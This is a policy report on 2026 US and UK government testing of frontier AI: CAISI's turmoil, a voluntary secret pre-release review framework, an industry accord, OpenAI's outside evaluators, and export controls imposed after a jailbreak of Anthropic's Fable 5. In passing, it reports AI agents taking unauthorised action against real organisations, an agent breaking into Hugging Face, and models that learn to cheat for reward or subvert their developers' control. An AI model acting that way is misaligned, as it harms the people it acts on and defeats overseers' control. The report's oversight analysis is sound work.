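CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. If both used the $10 million figure, UK AISI's budget would be about $80 million by AP's estimate and just under $60 million by Transformer's. They may have used different years or exchange rates, but on either estimate CAISI had far less money to test models that mostly come from the US.

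NIST also lists a CAISI agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems during procurement, and a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. These projects presumably draw on the same small staff as pre-deployment testing.

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but some of them probably had nothing to do with access from American developers. It had evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it could test without the developer's help. NIST said that some of the 40 evaluations involved unreleased models but didn't say how many, so the total doesn't show how often CAISI tested such models. If 10 of them did, CAISI tested about one unreleased model every two months, and if 30 did, it tested about three every two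 months, assuming one evaluation per model and a count that began in August 2024.

### Two departures in three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, and then removed him. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) described this as a change of plan, but Transformer and others reported that he had already been in the job for four days. Some officials believed the White House had forced him out because of its feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If they were right, the government removed a technically qualified director for reasons unrelated to testing.

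Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him in late April and left on 20 July. The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall had resigned and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns.

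AP reported that CAISI still had no permanent head on 8 November, 111 days after Fall left. An acting director can keep evaluations running, particularly with experienced technical staff. But Raman also had to manage the rest of NIST, and a temporary head is usually less able to defend the centre's role when other parts of government want to take it over.

### The halt to public reports

In early May 2026 CAISI seemed to be gaining influence. It had just announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios described the government as deepening its oversight. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI. The agreements may have remained in effect, since Google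 was reportedly still submitting models for review in late June.

Trump signed the order in the first week of June. According to the Journal's sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials then told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, explained that the order assigned a new classified testing process to the National Security Agency and two other bodies. Some officials were annoyed because they thought CAISI was already doing this work.

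The Journal reported that CAISI was still coordinating with other agencies and evaluating models internally, and Transformer also found that the internal evaluations were continuing. The restriction therefore applied to publication. There is no sign that it stopped companies from giving CAISI access, but it makes that access much harder for outsiders to verify.

The Journal relied on unnamed people, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in its statement to the paper. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican with no obvious partisan reason to invent the problem, took the halt seriously enough to write to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced the letter on 30 June. Budd (2026) asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent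 possible", arguing that this would help American companies that build models and the tests for them.

### Publishing again, on Chinese models

On 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months before it, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months before it. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and agent hijacking somewhat better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. This is limited reassurance, because anyone running the model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

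Six days later CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint study of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. The evaluators used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench.** The model tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
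- **The Last Ones.** The model attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models 28.5.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty, so one success in ten does not mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

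In the joint study, the evaluators tested closed American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. Outsiders normally can't do this without the developer's cooperation, so at least some American companies had given one or both institutes special access to their models. The study doesn't show which institute had this access or whether it came before the models were released.

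These two reports show that the halt was partial or temporary. Officials may have lifted it or decided that it did not cover Chinese models. NIST did not mention the halt in either report. NIST had apparently stopped publishing detailed results for American models long before June 2026. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from late 2024, and NIST's news list, though incomplete, includes no similar report since.

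Even the evaluations of Chinese models seem to have become narrower. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In August 2026 Khanna complained, citing press reports, that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. The key findings on GLM-5.2 support his complaint, since they cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship. CAISI may still have run censorship tests and kept the results inside the government.

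AP went further in November and wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The July reports show that this was not true of the whole period since June, though it may have been true of the autumn. In late November the centre's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news. Under its new name, the centre has also issued guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation, but this does not replace test results.

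The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission is almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Two former government officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be a more important change. Some critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and more money would not make the centre's findings more independent.

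### The request to test in America first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request is therefore fairly well established, although neither company confirmed it.

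The delay came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the White House wanted time to make American systems secure before foreign partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in government software. But the delay would also have given UK AISI, which had repeatedly found weaknesses that developers then fixed, less time to find them before launch.

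Given the request, withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI may not have been Anthropic's own idea, though the company could have refused. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and Mint wrote that the company appeared to be following the White House's request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

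UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. The American official had claimed that testing in the US first was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Both statements can be true if American evaluators finished with Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release.

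On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reported reversal rests on one newspaper's account, and permission to share a model does not mean that a company has shared it.

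### UK AISI without a mandate

UK AISI is a useful comparison because Britain never required developers to report test results or give access. UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of results. In a review of 2025, the institute described closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that included sharing data. The companies cooperated with a foreign government that could not compel them, before and after the US revoked its reporting requirement.

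UK AISI went through some of the same changes as its American counterpart. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name four months before US AISI dropped "Safety" from its own, so the shift towards security was not unique to the Trump administration. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, and de Zoete was in charge a year later. Neither the new name nor the changes in leadership appear to have interrupted its access.

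The two bodies differed more in what they told the public. During the summer of 2026, while CAISI was under restrictions, UK AISI continued to publish research, tools and evaluations. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited UK AISI, and not CAISI, with finding weaknesses. UK AISI had a larger staff, which may partly explain this, but it was also freer to discuss its findings.

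However, UK AISI is an imperfect control group because most of the models it tests come from American companies, several of which also dealt with CAISI. American policy can therefore affect British access directly, as it did in September, when the White House asked companies to hold models back. That interruption resulted from the request and came 20 months after the revocation, so the loss of the reporting duty is a poor explanation for it.

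## What did the US government ask of developers in 2026?

In 2026 the US government asked AI developers to let it examine the models most capable of hacking before other organisations received them. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June, provides for access of up to 30 days and lets each developer decide whether to grant it. Officials finished the detailed terms by 1 August but did not publish them, so outsiders know little about who takes part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a model that went through the process. In September six companies also promised internal controls and outside audits in an accord they signed with Trump.

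### How Mythos changed the policy

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing obstacles to AI development. As late as December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A legal analysis on Mondaq therefore called the 2026 order "a notable departure". It attributed the change to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves on a large scale.

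CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. The government was in much the same position as those partners, because attackers could use a similar model against its computers. The order fits this explanation, since it directs agencies to prioritise the defence of military and civilian federal systems, mostly within 30 days, before it mentions testing.

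Officials could also reconcile such a request with deregulation by presenting it as cyber defence. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," the White House posted on the day of the signing, according to PBS. CAISI had tested unreleased Anthropic models in 2025, so Ropes & Gray went too far in describing the order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. But the order did bring in the President and the intelligence agencies.

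News outlets reported in early May that Mythos might lead the administration to require review before release. If officials did consider a mandate, they soon dropped it. The draft that Trump planned to sign on 21 May relied on voluntary access.

Technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing ceremony when Trump called it off, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR wrote that he rejected the draft hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

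BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. It also routed consultation with NIST through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had delayed the order but failed to change most of it.

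The shorter period could still matter. UK AISI started work on OpenAI's biological safeguards about three months before GPT-5's release. A project like that might fit into 90 days but not into 30. A month is more reasonable for measuring how well a model can hack, which is the order's subject.

### What section 3 provides for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

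1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. They consult NIST and White House advisers.
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, in consultation with CISA and others.
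3. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations to receive the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix flaws in their systems.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as ending at its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could receive it on 1 September, two months before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the order's terms.

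The order does not specify who runs the hacking tests used to decide whether a model is covered, though it lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Officials can hardly make that decision before the model has been tested. Either the developer gives the government some access before the model counts as covered, or it runs the tests itself, which would require officials to share classified material.

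Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to turn the review into a licence, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 3(c) does not mention reporting, so a president who wanted to revive the 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act would not have to repeal section 3(c) first.

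### The 2023 duty and the 2026 request

The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Executive Order 14110. However, the government sought quite different things from developers under the two orders.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations, as an interim threshold | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
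| What the developer hands over | Information on training, security and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis", with no link to release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Compulsion | Legal duty under the Defense Production Act, with criminal penalties for wilful refusal | None |
| Agency | Commerce Department | NSA designates models; Treasury, NSA and CISA lead the design |
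| Secrecy | Public threshold and topics, confidential replies | Classified benchmark and threshold, unpublished framework |

The 2026 order lets officials run their own tests on a model, but only if the developer agrees. The 2023 duty did not provide for such tests. The 2026 order includes no request for the results of developers' own red-teaming, although the Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about those results. Neither order requires a developer to publish anything.

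The two triggers also cover different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have been below the 2023 threshold however good it was at hacking, but the NSA could designate it under the 2026 order. A model above that threshold that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would have come under the 2023 duty but not the new process. The capability test targets dangerous models more directly, but the 2026 order applies it only to hacking, while the earlier order also named biological weapons and loss of human control.

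Developers could calculate whether a planned model would cross the 2023 threshold. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on it.

### The unpublished framework

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. An official later said the administration was working with many more companies than those three, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, an article on the Croatian site tportal that cites Axios.

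The White House presented the final version of the arrangement to companies on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

The order does not require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was supposed to set rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property during government access, and to specify which partners would get models early. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret. A spokesperson added that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

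Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories disagree about how much regulation AI needs, which makes their agreement here more persuasive.

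The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but almost everything of substance was blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

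On 30 October the government withheld a further 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to provide, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

- **The framework.** A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- **A draft order.** Seven pages dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, which the government cited as its record on legal authority.
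- **Messages to AI companies.** Emails and one letter, 28 in all, sent between 25 June and 17 September to identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The two sides narrowed the request that month to four kinds of record, but this did not necessarily commit the government to releasing them.

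The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's earlier position that the document was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or parts of it may reveal the secret threshold. A court could still order them to release the rest.

### Who took part, and with which models

Companies do not have to disclose that they take part or what the government finds, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The table gives the public evidence for each company.

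| Company | Connection with the framework | Model submitted under it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reportedly edited the draft; briefed on 4 August | GPT-6 Astra, according to Sam Altman |
| Anthropic | Reportedly edited the draft; briefed on 4 August | Not known |
| Google | Reportedly edited the draft; expected at the briefing | Not known |
| Microsoft | Briefed on 4 August | Not known |
| Meta | Expected at the briefing | Not known |

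The briefing entries come from Fortune (2026), which named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies present, and from Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which named companies waiting to see the details. A company that attended the briefing did not necessarily submit a model, and even one that agreed to the framework in August could decide not to use it for its next release.

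CBS News reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted Astra to the US government. The claim is plausible, because UK AISI also tested the model before release, and if OpenAI was willing to show it to a foreign government, it had little reason to hide it from its own. But Altman's statement does not establish how long American evaluators had the model or what they found.

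The 28 messages are good evidence that the government used the trusted-partner process for at least one model. They do not show how many models went through it, since officials could have sent several messages about one model as they cleared more customers. The government said it withheld the messages because the lists of partners came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed the names.

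The earliest message predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials either were approving partners before they had settled the written terms or only later began to describe the model as covered. This fits Semafor's report that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, relays an allegation that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had chosen. The messages are compatible with that allegation, but the index does not identify their recipients.

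A senior official claimed in September that American testing came first for every new frontier model. If so, Claude Mythos 5.1 should have gone through the process too. Its restriction to American organisations looks much like a release to trusted partners, but Anthropic has not confirmed that the framework was the reason.

After the August briefing, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the process would exempt lower-cost open models. According to Semafor's *View*, the review would cover only the top products of American developers. A capable model from a Chinese developer such as Z.ai or Moonshot AI would therefore not be reviewed, though CAISI could test the public version.

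### The arguments over voluntary terms

A voluntary process can begin quickly. Officials completed the 2026 framework within 60 days, but the Commerce Department apparently still had no final rule for quarterly reports when Trump revoked the 2023 order, almost fifteen months after Biden signed it. Voluntary terms also let developers offer more than a regulator could easily demand, such as a model without safeguards and conversations with the engineers who built it.

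Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach" and its emphasis on repairing vulnerabilities early, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction, PBS reported. He worried that it is vague about how the NSA chooses models.

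The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risk. It also warned that government systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. A mandate would solve only the first of these problems. Officials can write a narrow definition into a law as easily as into a voluntary framework, and a compulsory review would increase the amount of sensitive information the government holds.

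Secrecy makes the other weaknesses harder to detect. If a company stopped submitting models, the public would probably not find out. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported on the day of the briefing.

Semafor's *View* column defended, or at least tolerated, the secrecy. It argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the government has no reliable method to hide. It said the real benefit of the review is to give officials a head start on new hacking capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but a weaker one to hide the terms on which companies take part, because details such as an intellectual property clause would be of little use to hackers.

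Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes a related objection. An evaluation is supposed to give outsiders some reason to trust a company's safety claims, and they cannot get that from a process they know nothing about. They may also suspect favouritism when officials let a model through, or a political grudge when officials object to one. The article accepts that officials should keep some details classified but proposes narrow restrictions instead of withholding everything.

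The secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly helped to edit it, while a start-up that has not seen it cannot easily judge whether to join or how to prepare. Most small developers will not train a model that crosses the threshold, so the disadvantage is probably modest for now. It could grow if customers began to treat the review as a sign of quality.

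The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres do not depend on money from developers, and they already have secure facilities, so the tests could stay secret. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would add time and cost to the review, but it would address much of the criticism without making the process compulsory.

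### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty, as Mascellino reported. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among the six.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

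1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to ensure that they do not break into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body makes its own assessment of the same controls.
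4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company responds.

The accord is broader than Executive Order 14409 in that it covers biological and chemical risks and what models do inside the company before release. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests. The reports go to the company's board, so the accord alone does not give officials or the public any results.

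The accord had no public timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA (2026) reported two deadlines:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls on their models' behaviour |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

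These dates make the promises easier to check. From 1 January, journalists can at least ask each company to name its auditor. The first deadline left companies 28 days to hire one and negotiate access to confidential systems, which is very little time unless they had already begun.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI had already announced agreements on 16 November with four research organisations to examine its models and safeguards from the inside. The company said this work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

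| Evaluator | What it examines | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can withhold some information and choose which staff the team speaks to |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal from October |
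| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for success. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward, which is a good reason to examine the training as well as the finished model. The evaluators can use some of the same material as OpenAI's staff, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved partway through training. Government testers did not have this access in the published 2024 tests.

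Apollo's terms are the clearest. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. The team is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that models do not do so under tough tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any omission affects its conclusions.

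Apollo may publish information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate, though readers might still never learn what the employee said.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

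Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further and argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral judge, but the restrictions it describes are real. The assessment still has some value because Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and state which questions it could not answer. A careful reader should therefore be able to tell where OpenAI limited the assessment.

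Commentators disagreed about how voluntary the agreements were. The blogger thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, whereas ITPro wrote that political pressure had forced it to sign. OpenAI had no legal duty to sign, but it was trying to recover from an incident in July in which its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in the week of ITPro's report, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

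## Was access still voluntary once the government had restricted a model?

Access was still legally voluntary in 2026, because no statute or order required developers to let US evaluators test their models. But in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for 18 days. A senior official later told Congress that other companies now knew the department had such tools. After that, a developer with a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's took a serious commercial risk if it refused access.

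### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had involved officials before it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This statement is the clearest evidence that US officials had access to Fable before the public, though Anthropic did not name the agencies or say how much of the testing they did. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had also told the government about the launch date several times and nobody objected.

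Fable and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against use for hacking. A serious flaw in Fable's safeguards could therefore have given the public something close to Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon reported a way to bypass the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, then raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

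| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends access for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still offline | Licence requirement dropped for listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Export controls end | Export controls end |
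| 1 July | Public access returns | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser, gave the administration's reasons on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused.

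Other reported reasons are harder to confirm. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites Semafor's sources as saying the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with it. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If the Post was right, Amazon's finding gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted.

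Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that no developer can block every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced.

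Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The comparison is good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have, but it does not show that Fable's safeguards would have withstood a better one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's finding alarmed officials because it convinced them that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow.

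### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau had previously surveyed AI developers under Executive Order 14110.

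The government used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence, effective immediately. Lutnick's letter came one day after Jassy's call. Under normal rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and then binds every company in the same position. The Bureau had begun this process for its quarterly reporting rule but apparently never finished it.

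The Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). The government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The letter restricted only foreign nationals, wherever they were. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a visiting researcher in Boston or to let many of its own engineers use the models. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and violations could have brought criminal penalties, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

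The legal basis was uncertain. Fable's users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence uses by particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter would have stopped a Canadian accountant from using Fable.

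Rozenshtein nevertheless found the authority "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. That argument would better support controlling those answers than banning all foreign use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

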